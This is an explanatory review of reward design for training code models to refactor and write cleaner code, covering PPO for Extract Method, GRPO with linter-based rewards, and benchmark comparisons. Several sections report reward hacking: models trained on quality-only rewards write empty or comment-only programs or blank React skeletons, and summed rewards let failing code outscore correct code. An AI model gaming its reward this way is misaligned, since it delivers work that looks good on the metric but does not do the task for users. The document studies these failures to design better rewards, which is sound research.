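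The two Anthropic rows show why it is hard to choose a reward. Claude Code broke far fewer programs than Sonnet, which was given a single prompt, but it mostly renamed variables, reordered code and fixed formatting, which left the CodeHealth score unchanged in most files. It worked in batches of up to 400 files and couldn't run any code, which may have encouraged light edits. A reward based only on tests would favor Claude Code's results, while one that also required a higher CodeHealth score would favor Sonnet's. Borg and colleagues note that the light edits may still be useful, because earlier research found that developers locate defects faster when variables have appropriate names.

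### Feedback shifts agents towards extraction

Agents' preference for renames depends partly on the information they have. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B refactor 24,620 contest programs twice, without ever seeing the tests. In one run, the agent relied on its own judgment. In the other, it could call a CodeScene tool that listed the code smells and the CodeHealth score, and they told it to keep working until no smells remained.

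In Java, the feedback raised Extract Method from 6% to 45% of all refactorings and cut variable renames from 41% to 16%. The agent made fewer than half as many refactorings in total but about three times as many method extractions, so even a fairly small model can restructure code much more than it does by default.

With feedback, the share of Java programs that passed the tests and gained a higher CodeHealth score rose from 33.6% to 54.8%. This measure of success is generous because the agent was working towards the same score the team used to grade it. The share that passed the tests, regardless of score, fell from 77.2% to 68.6%. For the lowest-scoring files, the added breakage outweighed the gains, so the agent did better without feedback. Feedback began to help at scores ranging from 4.9 in C++ to 7.1 in Python.

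The extractions also left more methods with too many arguments. When an agent moves a block out of a long method into a new one, the new method needs the local variables that the block used, and the simplest solution is to pass them all as arguments. The original Java programs contained 1,080 cases of the "Excess Arguments" smell. Refactoring raised this to about 2,800 without feedback and 4,825 with it. Average CodeHealth still rose, because the agent had removed so many long, complex and deeply nested methods.

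## Rewarding a named refactoring: Extract Method trained with PPO

In the CodeScene experiment, feedback moved an agent from renaming variables towards extracting methods without changing the model. Palit and Sharma (2024), in *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning*, made an early attempt to train models to extract methods. Their reward checks whether the output is valid Java and contains one named refactoring, Extract Method, but doesn't estimate quality.

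In this example of Extract Method, the calculation of an order's total moves into its own method, and a call takes its place:

```java
// before
void printInvoice(Order order) {
    double total = 0;
    for (Item item : order.items) {
        total += item.price * item.quantity;
    }
    System.out.println("Total: " + total);
}

// after
void printInvoice(Order order) {
    System.out.println("Total: " + totalOf(order));
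}

double totalOf(Order order) {
    double total = 0;
    for (Item item : order.items) {
        total += item.price * item.quantity;
    }
    return total;
}
```

Development environments offer Extract Method as a menu command, but the programmer has to select the lines and name the new method. Palit and Sharma wanted a model to do both.

### Detecting a refactoring

RefactoringMiner, the tool that Horikawa and colleagues used on agents' commits, supplied both the training examples and part of the reward. It compares syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts. In the tree for the old `printInvoice`, for example, the method contains a loop, which contains an assignment. The tree leaves out spacing and line breaks, so reformatting doesn't count as a change.

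Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), who work on the tool, describe how it detects Extract Method. The tool pairs the methods that exist in both versions and matches their statements, starting with simple statements and then the loops and conditionals around them. If some statements from the old method have no match and the method now calls a newly added one, the tool compares the leftover statements with the new method's body. It reports Extract Method if more statements match than don't.

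In the example, the refactoring removes three statements from `printInvoice`: the declaration of `total`, the loop and the line inside it. All three appear in `totalOf`, where only the `return` has no counterpart, so there are three matches and one mismatch.

### Supervised training, then PPO

Palit and Sharma searched the history of 1,618 Java repositories for Extract Method and saved each affected method before and after the change. They dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, because one of their models could not accept longer inputs. This left 26,949 examples for supervised training and 6,528 for reinforcement learning, including those reserved for validation and testing. The limit also cut the average length of the original methods from about 410 tokens to 185, so the data lacks many of the long methods that most need splitting.

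The researchers trained four small code models from the early 2020s. In the supervised stage, a model reads the old method and learns to reproduce the developer's new version token by token. This teaches it what extractions look like, but the training loss may penalize a token that stops the code from compiling no more than a harmless difference in a name.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own version and receives the sum of three scores:

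R = R_syntax + R_compile + R_detect

The syntax score is +1 if the code parses and −1 if it doesn't. The compilation score is +1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The detection score is +1 if RefactoringMiner finds an Extract Method refactoring and −1 if it doesn't.

| Output | Syntax | Compilation | Detection | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't parse, with no extraction detected | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
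| The original method, unchanged | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| An extraction that parses but doesn't compile | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| An extraction that compiles | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

An unchanged program would pass every behavior test but gets a reward of only 1, while an extraction that doesn't compile gets 2. Giving credit for detection only if the code compiles would fix this. The reward also doesn't include any tests, so an extraction that compiles but changes the program's behavior still gets 3.

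Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses these rewards to update the model. Xiaomi compares each attempt with the average of a group, whereas PPO trains an extra part of the network to predict the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. If the prediction is 1.8 and an attempt receives 3, the advantage is +1.2, and training makes that output more likely. An attempt that receives 1 has an advantage of −0.8 and becomes less likely.

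"Proximal" refers to keeping each update small, since a few lucky attempts could otherwise push the model a long way in a bad direction. In Palit and Sharma's version, training maximizes

J = E[(π_new / π_old) × A] − β × KL

Here A is the advantage, and π_new / π_old is how much more likely the updated model is to produce the output than the model that wrote it. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. The penalty helps the model keep what it learned in the supervised stage.

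### Results

Code-T5 did best of the four models.

| Code-T5 | Supervised only | PPO only | Supervised, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 78.6% | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| Compiles | 72.1% | 22.3% | 79.8% |
| Extract Method detected | 66.4% | 20.2% | 74.9% |
| Unit tests passed, of 122 | 41 | 21 | 66 |
| BLEU | 67.80 | 38.80 | 75.91 |
| CodeBLEU | 53.13 | 31.99 | 61.87 |

The unit tests are the most informative measure because they were not part of the reward. GPT-4o wrote them for 122 methods from the test data, and Palit and Sharma checked them by hand. PPO raised the number passed from 41 to 66 but the number of outputs that compiled by only about nine, so it did more than remove compilation errors. After PPO, 56 tests still failed, about 30 of them on code that compiled.

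One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The original method, from an AWS encryption library, throws an `IndexOutOfBoundsException` when it finds no matching record. The supervised model's version couldn't compile because it declared a new method without parameters but called it with an argument. The PPO-trained model's version fixed the parameters but threw an `IllegalArgumentException`, so code written to catch the original exception would miss it. That version would probably have received the full reward.

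BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the developer's version, and CodeBLEU also compares syntax and data flow. The two scores rose by 11.96% and 16.45% relative to the supervised model, or by 8 to 9 points each. Neither measures quality well, because most of a method's text stays the same whichever lines move, so even a poor extraction shares a lot with the developer's version. Choosing a better name than the developer's also lowers the score. Text similarity was a poor guide to correctness too. With PLBART, another of the four models, PPO lowered ROUGE, a similar overlap score, from 80.62 to 69.68 but raised the number of tests passed from 38 to 58.

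PPO without the supervised stage did badly for all four models. A likely reason is that a model that almost never produces a valid extraction rarely receives the reward that would reinforce one.

### Structural checks in later benchmarks

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has 100 refactoring tasks in nine Python repositories, with structural checks written by hand. Each task involves at least two files and has 6.5 checks on average. In one task, from the web-scraping library Scrapy, the agent has to put the parameters of the decompression function `gunzip` into a new class called `GunzipParams`. The checks parse the files and look for the class, its two attributes, the function's new signature and an updated caller.

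These checks never run `gunzip`, so a version that no longer decompressed anything could pass. They would also reject good solutions that write the class as a dataclass, as Python programmers often do. A dataclass lists its fields without assigning them to `self`, and the check for the two attributes accepts only explicit assignments.

With short instructions, an agent running GPT-4 solved 22% of the tasks, while a human developer with five minutes per task solved 87%. In a later conference poster, Gautam and colleagues report 76% for a custom agent with "reasoning oversight". They also propose using syntax-tree checks to create more automatically verifiable tasks for reasoning models.

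*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,099 refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. It excludes commits that also changed functionality and those where no test ran the refactored code. A model receives a method, the name of the refactoring to apply and information about the surrounding code. To succeed, its output must compile, pass the project's tests and contain the requested refactoring, which RefactoringMiner checks structurally.

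Both kinds of check are necessary because each rejected outputs that the other accepted. DeepSeek-V3 produced 554 outputs that compiled and passed the tests, but 97 of them (17.5%) did not contain the requested refactoring. A reward based only on tests would have counted those as successes. RefactoringMiner found the requested refactoring in 674 outputs, but 217 of them failed to compile or failed a test. In a workflow where one GPT-4o-mini agent reviewed another's code, some outputs contained empty methods that passed the tests, and only the structural check rejected them.

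DeepSeek-V3 solved 41.6% of the tasks overall. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.1-Codex solved 151 of a sample of 200, or 75.5%. It solved 82.6% of the tasks that required a single operation but only 39.4% of the compound ones, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. The sample included just 33 compound tasks. Current agents may well score higher, since the model dates from late 2025.

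In most of its failures, Codex made only part of the requested change or made a different one. A different change might have been just as good, but the benchmark accepts only the named refactoring. This rule is reasonable if a user asked for that specific refactoring, but it penalizes good alternatives if the user only wants cleaner code.

### When an extraction is worth making

A structural check confirms that an extraction happened, but not that it helped. Suppose a model refactors `printInvoice` like this:

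```java
void printInvoice(Order order) {
    double total = 0;
    for (Item item : order.items) {
        total += item.price * item.quantity;
    }
    doStuff(total);
}

void doStuff(double total) {
    System.out.println("Total: " + total);
}
```

The code compiles and behaves as before. The only statement in `doStuff` matches the one removed from `printInvoice`, which satisfies the detector's rule, so Palit and Sharma's reward would be 3, the same as for extracting `totalOf`. But the code is harder to read, because a vague name hides a line that was already clear.

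Training could even favor such extractions, since moving one line is less likely to break the code than moving a block that uses several local variables. The rise in Code-T5's BLEU score is weak evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale, because trivial extractions would tend to look less like the developers' versions. The length and names of the extracted methods would be better evidence.

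Whether an extraction is useful depends on its purpose. For *Why We Refactor?*, Silva, Tsantalis and Valente (2016) emailed developers shortly after they had refactored code and asked why. They found 11 purposes for Extract Method. The most common were reusing the code elsewhere (43 cases), offering an alternative set of parameters (25) and making a long method easier to read (21). A reward function could check for reuse by counting calls to the new method, but there is no such simple test for readability.

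One developer in the same study did the reverse of Extract Method. A method had only one line and one caller, so the developer moved the line back into the caller and deleted the method. Silva and colleagues found 13 cases of developers removing methods that were unnecessary or had become trivial. A reward for extraction alone can teach a model to create such methods.

Training on Palit and Sharma's data doesn't teach a model when to leave a method alone either, because every example is a method that a developer had decided to split. RefactorBench and SWE-Refactor also specify the change in advance, as does any benchmark with rules written for each task, such as CodeTaste. These benchmarks measure how well an agent carries out a design decision that someone else has made.

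### A plan to train against superficial renaming

A project at Lund University plans to reward a higher quality score instead of a named operation. Hagatulah (2026), in *Fine Tuning LLM to improve code quality*, writes that models with 7 to 30 billion parameters often make superficial edits, such as renaming variables, when they should be fixing the design. The project began in June 2026 and runs until July 2027. It will train Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano, first on synthetic examples selected with CodeHealth and then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the CodeHealth score.

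In early benchmarking, 10% of the untrained model's refactorings passed the tests, and 8% both passed and improved the code's measured quality. So most of the refactorings that worked were more than renames, and this model's main problem seems to be that it breaks the code. That is a good reason to begin with supervised training, since PPO worked poorly without it for Palit and Sharma.

A CodeHealth reward would give little or no credit for a rename, even a useful one. It would probably encourage extraction, even when the extracted method needs too many arguments. CodeHealth feedback also encouraged extraction in Hagatulah's earlier experiment with Borg and Söderberg.

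## Rewarding clean linter and complexity reports: the 2025 GRPO experiment

In an earlier experiment, from June 2025, Robeyns and Aitchison trained three open-weight models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 Python problems (*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, 2025). Half of the reward was based on the combined reports of several static analyzers and was higher when they reported fewer issues. The planned Lund reward relies instead on one company's quality score.

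### Small editing problems and a long list of checks

Robeyns and Aitchison used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the problems because they found the standard benchmarks too simple for quality metrics to distinguish between solutions. Each problem has a description, some suboptimal starting code, an ideal solution and unit tests. Some categories sound like refactoring, such as "extract function", "remove duplication" and "variable renaming", while others involve fixing a bug or finding a faster algorithm. The published examples are all single functions with no surrounding project, so the experiment tested small-scale code writing and editing rather than the refactoring of a repository.

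In one problem, a function adds up the priorities of a list of tasks after a series of updates. The starting code hashes every category name with MD5, an outdated algorithm, for no purpose. It also writes to a log file that it never closes, and it searches a list where it could use a dictionary. Removing the logging would count as changing behavior under a strict definition of refactoring, but tests that check only the returned total would still pass.

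To score the answers, Robeyns and Aitchison built a library that follows a published list of code weaknesses from an industry consortium. It runs existing tools for cyclomatic complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security holes and type errors. It adds custom checks for problems such as overly broad exception handlers and loops that never end. A full analysis takes less than a second. Each finding has a severity, which sets its weight:

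| Severity | Info | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

W is the sum of the weights of all findings, and the scores follow from it:

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format is 1 if the answer contains one well-formed block of code. Correctness is the share of unit tests that pass.

### How GRPO compares attempts

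Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with its group's average, as Xiaomi does, but also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here is a group of four attempts that all pass the tests:

| W | Quality | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.13 |
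| 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.67 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −1.03 |

With tests alone, all four advantages would be zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in reward the same weight as a large one. Suppose seven of eight attempts get the same reward and the eighth gets slightly more because only it has a docstring. Its advantage is about +2.65. The advantage would be the same if the eighth were instead the only one to pass the tests, with equal quality scores. So once a model reliably solves a problem, minor linter findings can produce updates as large as those that taught it to solve the problem.

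### A wrong program can beat a correct one

Because the reward is a sum, a high quality score can make up for failed tests. Take a correct program with one medium and one low finding, so that W = 3.5, and compare it with a program that fails every test but has no findings:

correct, W = 3.5: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/4.5 = 0.61

wrong, W = 0: 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70

The wrong program wins whenever the correct one has a W above 1.5, so two low-severity findings are enough.

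A test gate changes this. The simplest version multiplies quality by correctness without changing the rest of the formula. A stricter version counts quality only if every test passes.

| Program | Sum, as in the experiment | Quality × share of tests passed | Quality only if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass, W = 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Half the tests pass, W = 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
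| No tests pass, W = 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With multiplication, the correct program scores only slightly higher than the one that fails half its tests, and with a W above 4 it would again score lower. The strict gate makes more sense for refactoring, because the program worked to begin with.

The sum also reverses the incentive to leave the code alone. An untouched program that passes its tests with W = 9 scores 0.55, while a spotless rewrite that fails every test scores 0.70, so the rewrite is worth attempting even if it is certain to fail. Under the strict gate, a spotless rewrite that either passes or fails every test is worth attempting only if the chance of failure is below about 56%.

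The sum may be the better choice when the model is weak. If most attempts fail at least one test, a strict gate withholds the quality reward from those attempts, and the model learns little about quality. The sum provides a quality signal on every attempt, but the model may learn to write tidy code faster than it learns to write correct code.

### The last finding pays the most

Removing a finding raises quality much more when a program has few findings than when it has many. Removing a program's only finding, if it is low-severity, raises quality from 0.5 to 1 and the reward by 0.25. Going from ten low-severity findings to nine raises the reward by about 0.0045, or 1/55 as much.

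The severity weights don't prevent this. Clearing one info-level remark from otherwise spotless code adds 0.17 to the reward, while fixing a critical flaw in code whose other findings have a combined weight of 10 adds only 0.02. A partial cleanup of very messy code therefore adds almost nothing to the reward, even though it is often a sensible way to refactor old code.

GRPO's rescaling partly offsets this by magnifying small differences when all the attempts pass. But if some attempts fail, the 0.3 for correctness makes a difference of 0.0045 negligible.

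W also counts total findings, not findings per line, so a shorter program tends to score higher because it has less code to flag. The models trained on quality wrote shorter code on average. Robeyns and Aitchison consider this a benefit because shorter answers cost less to generate.

### Results

Robeyns and Aitchison compared each model with a version trained without the quality term, using validation problems that neither model had trained on.

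| Model | Quality, trained without → with the quality term | Correctness, trained without → with the quality term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Qwen improved on both measures. It isn't clear why a quality reward would help it pass more tests, and some of the gain may be luck because there were so few problems. Llama's correctness hardly changed.

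The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's correctness score fell by more than a quarter. Under the reward formula, these changes still raise the total by about 0.01, because the quality gain, weighted at 0.5, adds 0.037 and the correctness loss, weighted at 0.3, subtracts only 0.026. A small model for which tidy code is easier to produce than correct code can increase its reward this way.

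The quality scores in the table come from the same library that supplied the reward, so they mainly show that training worked. Kadam's October 2026 comparison includes trained models scored on measures that were not part of the reward.

### What the raters preferred

Robeyns and Aitchison made one independent check for reward hacking. They showed people pairs of solutions, one from each version of Qwen, in random order and without labels, and told them only to click on the higher-quality snippet. The raters chose the quality-trained version's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

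This is good evidence that Qwen had not learned to write empty or absurd programs. It says much less about maintainability, because nobody had to change the code. The paper's main example is a function that adds up the elements of a list at Fibonacci positions (0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The version trained without the quality reward imports `math` and never uses it, and it handles an index error that cannot occur. The quality-trained version drops both and declares its types:

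```python
def solution(data: list[int]) -> int:
```

A rater would have good reason to prefer the quality-trained version. Its type hints show callers what to pass in and let a type checker catch mistakes, and an unused import can make a reader wonder what it's for. But changing the function to sum the elements at prime positions instead would mean replacing the same loop in both versions. The quality-trained version also has an unnecessary special case for empty lists, since the rest of the function already returns 0 for them.

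Other examples in the paper have flaws. One function from the quality-trained model computes an MD5 hash of its input but never uses it, and has two nearly identical nested loops that could be one. Another has a type hint saying it returns an integer, but it returns the text "Overflow" when the result is too large. The wrong hint is worse than no hint because a programmer may rely on it.

The paper's list of checks covers the unused hash and the wrong type, so more training might have removed them. The list doesn't include duplicated logic, so the reward wouldn't encourage the model to merge the loops. If documentation and type hints were added to the shipping example, the version with three copied helpers and the version with a single lookup table would probably both get a perfect score.

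### When the reward ignores function

Tests still counted for 30% of Robeyns and Aitchison's reward. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues left tests out and rewarded a model only for code in which an analyzer found no defects. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments.

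Their method, called REAL, uses PPO and adds a test score:

R = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and code that doesn't run gets −1. With equal weights on quality and correctness, a clean program that fails every test receives 0.5, as does a program that passes every test but has one defect reported by the analyzer. An empty program can avoid the −1 penalty because it can run without errors.

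Yao and colleagues then compared the rewards on 519 Python programming problems. Here they counted code as "clean" if the type checker Mypy reported nothing, so the measure largely reflects type annotations.

| Reward | 0.5B model: passes tests | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B model: passes tests | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
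| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality-only reward, the smaller model wrote almost perfectly clean code that almost never worked. The larger one lost only 2.5 percentage points of correctness, even though it got no reward for passing tests. This is plausibly because it could already solve many of the problems and could easily satisfy Mypy by adding annotations to its usual solutions. Whether a quality-only reward makes correctness collapse therefore seems to depend on which way of producing clean code is easiest for the model.

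Rewarding only tests can make code quality worse. On a set of database tasks, it cut the share of the 7B model's programs without detected security holes from 88% to 6%. The combined reward raised that share to 100%.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) saw a more obvious collapse in *BoT-GRPO*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web interfaces in React, a JavaScript library. When the reward used only a compiler and the linter ESLint, about 74% of the resulting programs compiled. But the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton with a header and a few input fields, followed by placeholder text and repeated fragments, which typically produced a blank page. Adding a language model that read the code and scored whether it did the task fixed the problem.

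In a milder form of collapse, the code just gets shorter. *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Skopin and Kotelnikov, 2026) trained two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer on short Python problems. When the reward consisted only of penalties from the linter Ruff, the models tended towards shorter answers with fewer violations, and correctness did not reliably improve. Adding unit tests to the reward reduced the problem, and the best combined setup raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 13 percentage points.

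In all of these experiments, models wrote new code. In a refactoring task, an empty program would fail the existing tests, so a strict gate would give it no quality reward. Harmful shortening is harder to detect, because removing an untested error check can lower W just as removing duplicated code can.

### Pylint and Ruff as training signals

Researchers are also drawn to linters because they take little compute. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a Pylint score could replace running tests during training. Pylint rates a program from 0 to 10, and they used that rating divided by 10 as the reward for any code that parsed. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems.

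| Model | HumanEval, before → after | MBPP, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% → 85.4% | 82.5% → 86.2% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% → 85.4% | 85.2% → 86.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% → 67.7% | 70.1% → 72.5% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% → 73.8% | 76.5% → 78.6% |

The percentages are the share of short Python problems solved on the first attempt. Correctness rose in seven of the eight comparisons, although the reward never involved running the code. Pylint reports some real errors, such as undefined names, which may explain part of the improvement. The differences are small, though, and each model had only one training run with this reward. Qwen's drop on HumanEval is five problems out of 164.

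None of the models collapsed here. They were larger than the ones in the Ruff experiment, and by default Pylint divides the number of violations by the number of statements, so cutting code doesn't automatically raise the score. But dividing this way means a model could raise its score by adding harmless statements.

For the two models that write code from left to right, training with rewards based on running tests took about twice as long as training with the rewards that needed the least computation, while the Pylint reward added little time. Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness, and they note that this leaves out readability and maintainability. Their result supports using a linter to help a model write working code, but it doesn't show whether the code became easier to change.

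*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of linter rewards. In standard GRPO, every token of an attempt has the same advantage, so if an attempt with an unused import does well overall, training makes that import more likely too. A linter reports where each violation is, so the paper's method applies the penalty to the tokens responsible. It spreads the test result evenly over the code, because a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line.

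The reward also gave the linter a small weight, 0.1, compared with 0.7 for unit tests. If each score runs from 0 to 1, no wrong program can beat a correct one under these weights. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from solving 46.0% of MBPP problems to 65.3%. The experiment had no run without the linter and no count of violations before and after training, so the linter's contribution is unknown.

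Penalizing individual tokens works for problems like an unused import or a bare exception handler, but design problems are harder to locate. If the same calculation appears in five files, no single line is at fault, and an analyzer that checks only one file at a time won't detect the duplication.

The coding company Cosine tried to deal with this in its commercial model Lumen Outpost. *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how Cosine added penalties for complexity, duplication, dead code and departures from the project's conventions to a correctness check. Cosine scores each edit together with the surrounding codebase, so the reward can penalize a new function that repeats an existing one. Cosine reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than its underlying model, Kimi K2.6, on the Slop-Bench benchmark. The announcement doesn't include the reward formula or how much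 each penalty contributed.

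## Whether analyzer gains show up on other measures: the October 2026 comparison

Any reward built from analyzer reports, including Cosine's, leaves open whether the resulting code also does better on measures the reward didn't use. Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any kind of quality other than the one they set out to improve, such as security in a study about readability. Kadam then reran a range of methods on the same models and tasks, and scored the code with both analyzers and held-out measures.

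### The setup

Most of the tasks involve writing new code, usually a single Python function. The maintainability scores come mainly from two benchmarks, RACE and NoFunEval. In RACE, the model writes a program that must also meet a stated requirement, for example about naming or function length. In NoFunEval, the model edits existing code, which is closer to refactoring.

The main comparison uses Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models with 31 and 26 billion parameters. Six of the methods need no training: an instruction to write good code, a plan written before the code, self-critique, a separate reviewer, retrieved style guides, and a feedback loop with an analyzer. Kadam also trained the two Gemma models in three ways. Each method could use up to 1, 4, 8 or 16 model calls per task, including calls to a critic or reviewer. The results below are for four calls unless stated otherwise.

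Kadam scored maintainability in four ways:

- the number of maintainability issues per 1,000 lines reported by the analyzer SonarQube
- the average cognitive complexity of a function
- ratings from 1 to 5 by two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol
- ratings from 1 to 5 by two people who didn't know which method had produced the code

The issue count is not independent of the methods, because the feedback loop uses findings from Pylint and two security tools, and SonarQube includes those tools' reports in its count. Complexity, the ratings, and two security benchmarks that test or attack the finished program are held out.

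### Why best-of-n is the baseline

Kadam compared each method with best-of-n at the same number of calls, because a method that makes four calls has more chances to produce good code than a single attempt. Best-of-n makes separate attempts, discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of analyzer findings.

This simple procedure can achieve a lot. If a share p of a model's attempts have no findings, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is clean is

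1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, one attempt is clean 20% of the time, while four attempts include a clean one 59% of the time.

The results for the instruction to write good code show how a missing baseline can mislead. With four calls, ranked in the same way as best-of-4, the instruction left fewer issues than a single ordinary attempt on all four models. With one call, it left 3.99 to 7.11 more issues per 1,000 lines than an ordinary attempt, and the code was 9% to 14% longer. The apparent benefit therefore came from choosing among four attempts, and the instruction itself raised the issue count.

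Self-critique left 0.92 to 4.08 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than a single attempt, but 4.16 to 5.36 more than best-of-4. Results on the held-out measures were similar. Kadam made 16 comparisons for each method, covering four measures (complexity, the Opus judge and the two security benchmarks) on four models. Best-of-4 was at least as good as the instruction, planning, self-critique, the reviewer and retrieval in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons with each, meaning that any disadvantage was within the 95% margin of error.

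### The analyzer feedback loop

In the feedback loop, the model writes a program and receives up to three findings per round, with security problems first. It then revises the code, and the loop keeps the revision only if the example tests pass and the number of findings falls.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines, best-of-4 → loop | Cognitive complexity, best-of-4 → loop | Opus judge's rating, best-of-4 → loop |
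|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.32 → 7.81 | 7.26 → 7.75 | 4.73 → 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.82 → 11.31 | 10.40 → 9.79 | 3.92 → 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.23 → 10.19 | 8.86 → 9.01 | 4.48 → 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.65 → 10.80 | 9.91 → 9.44 | 4.27 → 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues per 1,000 lines as best-of-4, a difference of 7.51 to 10.51. Complexity, however, was clearly worse for Opus and clearly better for gpt-oss, and the difference was within the margin of error for both Gemma models. The Opus judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models, and the GPT judge rated it clearly lower for three.

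Compared with a single attempt, the loop raised the Opus judge's rating on three of the four models, but it gained less than best-of-4 did with the same number of calls. A plausible reason is that best-of-4 chooses among four complete programs, which may be organized differently, while the loop patches one program and can keep its poor structure. For example, a finding about an unused variable is easy to fix and gives the model no reason to reorganize the surrounding function.

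Security is a useful parallel because it has a more direct test. On one set of tasks, the loop reduced the share of programs with a reported security issue by 17 to 22 percentage points compared with best-of-4. On BaxBench, a different set of tasks where programs must work and withstand real attacks, the loop showed no clear advantage on any model. This comparison has no equally direct test of maintainability, so an analyzer's blind spots there would be harder to notice.

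### Training for clean code

Kadam trained each Gemma model in three ways. Supervised training used solutions that passed the tests and had no findings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of passing solutions and made the one with fewer findings more likely. GRPO, the group-based method that Robeyns and Aitchison used, rewarded solutions that passed the tests and had no findings. Kadam avoided a reward for quality alone because the REAL experiments had shown that it can produce empty programs.

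The trained models also made four attempts per task and used the same ranking, so any gain over best-of-4 is in addition to the gain from selection.

| Four attempts, best one kept | 31B: issues | 31B: complexity | 31B: Opus judge | 26B: issues | 26B: complexity | 26B: Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 | 20.65 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| Supervised | 16.73 | 8.46 | 4.54 | 18.08 | 9.61 | 4.37 |
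| DPO | 15.08 | 8.73 | 4.51 | 16.68 | 9.71 | 4.19 |
| GRPO | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 | 13.96 | 9.37 | 4.44 |

GRPO left 6.30 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-4 on the larger model and 6.69 fewer on the smaller one. At 16 calls, GRPO was the only training method that still beat best-of-n on issues.

The held-out measures barely changed. In 21 of 24 comparisons (three kinds of training, two models and four measures), the difference was within the margin of error. The other three were all for the 26B model, where the Opus judge rated supervised training and GRPO slightly above best-of-4 and DPO slightly below it. Complexity was a little lower than the untrained model's in all six cases, so training may have made a small improvement that the experiment was too imprecise to confirm.

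Robeyns and Aitchison's raters clearly preferred the quality-trained model's code, while Kadam's raters scored GRPO only 0.07 points above best-of-4. The two results are compatible because Robeyns and Aitchison compared two trained models, neither of which had a ranker to choose among several attempts. A reward for clean reports can improve a model's typical output and still add little for a user who could generate four attempts and keep the cleanest.

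### The cost in correctness

The feedback loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests, but some models still did worse on hidden tests. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the loop's solve rate was lower than that of a single attempt by 6.17 percentage points with Opus, 9.94 with Gemma 31B and 5.05 with Gemma 26B. It was 3.59 points higher with gpt-oss, the weakest of the four models on this benchmark. After GRPO, Gemma 31B scored 7.72 points below its untrained single attempt, while Gemma 26B scored 3.69 points above.

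These losses may be partly specific to HumanEval+. The models may have seen its problems in training, and two of them already solved 96%, which left more room to fall than to rise. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, no method differed clearly from a single attempt, but the margins of error were about six points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

Kadam also ran the methods on DeepSWE, which has 113 long tasks in real repositories. The loop lowered Opus's success rate from 75.17% to 66.24% and made no clear difference for the other three models. DeepSWE measures only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the solutions that still passed were easier to maintain.

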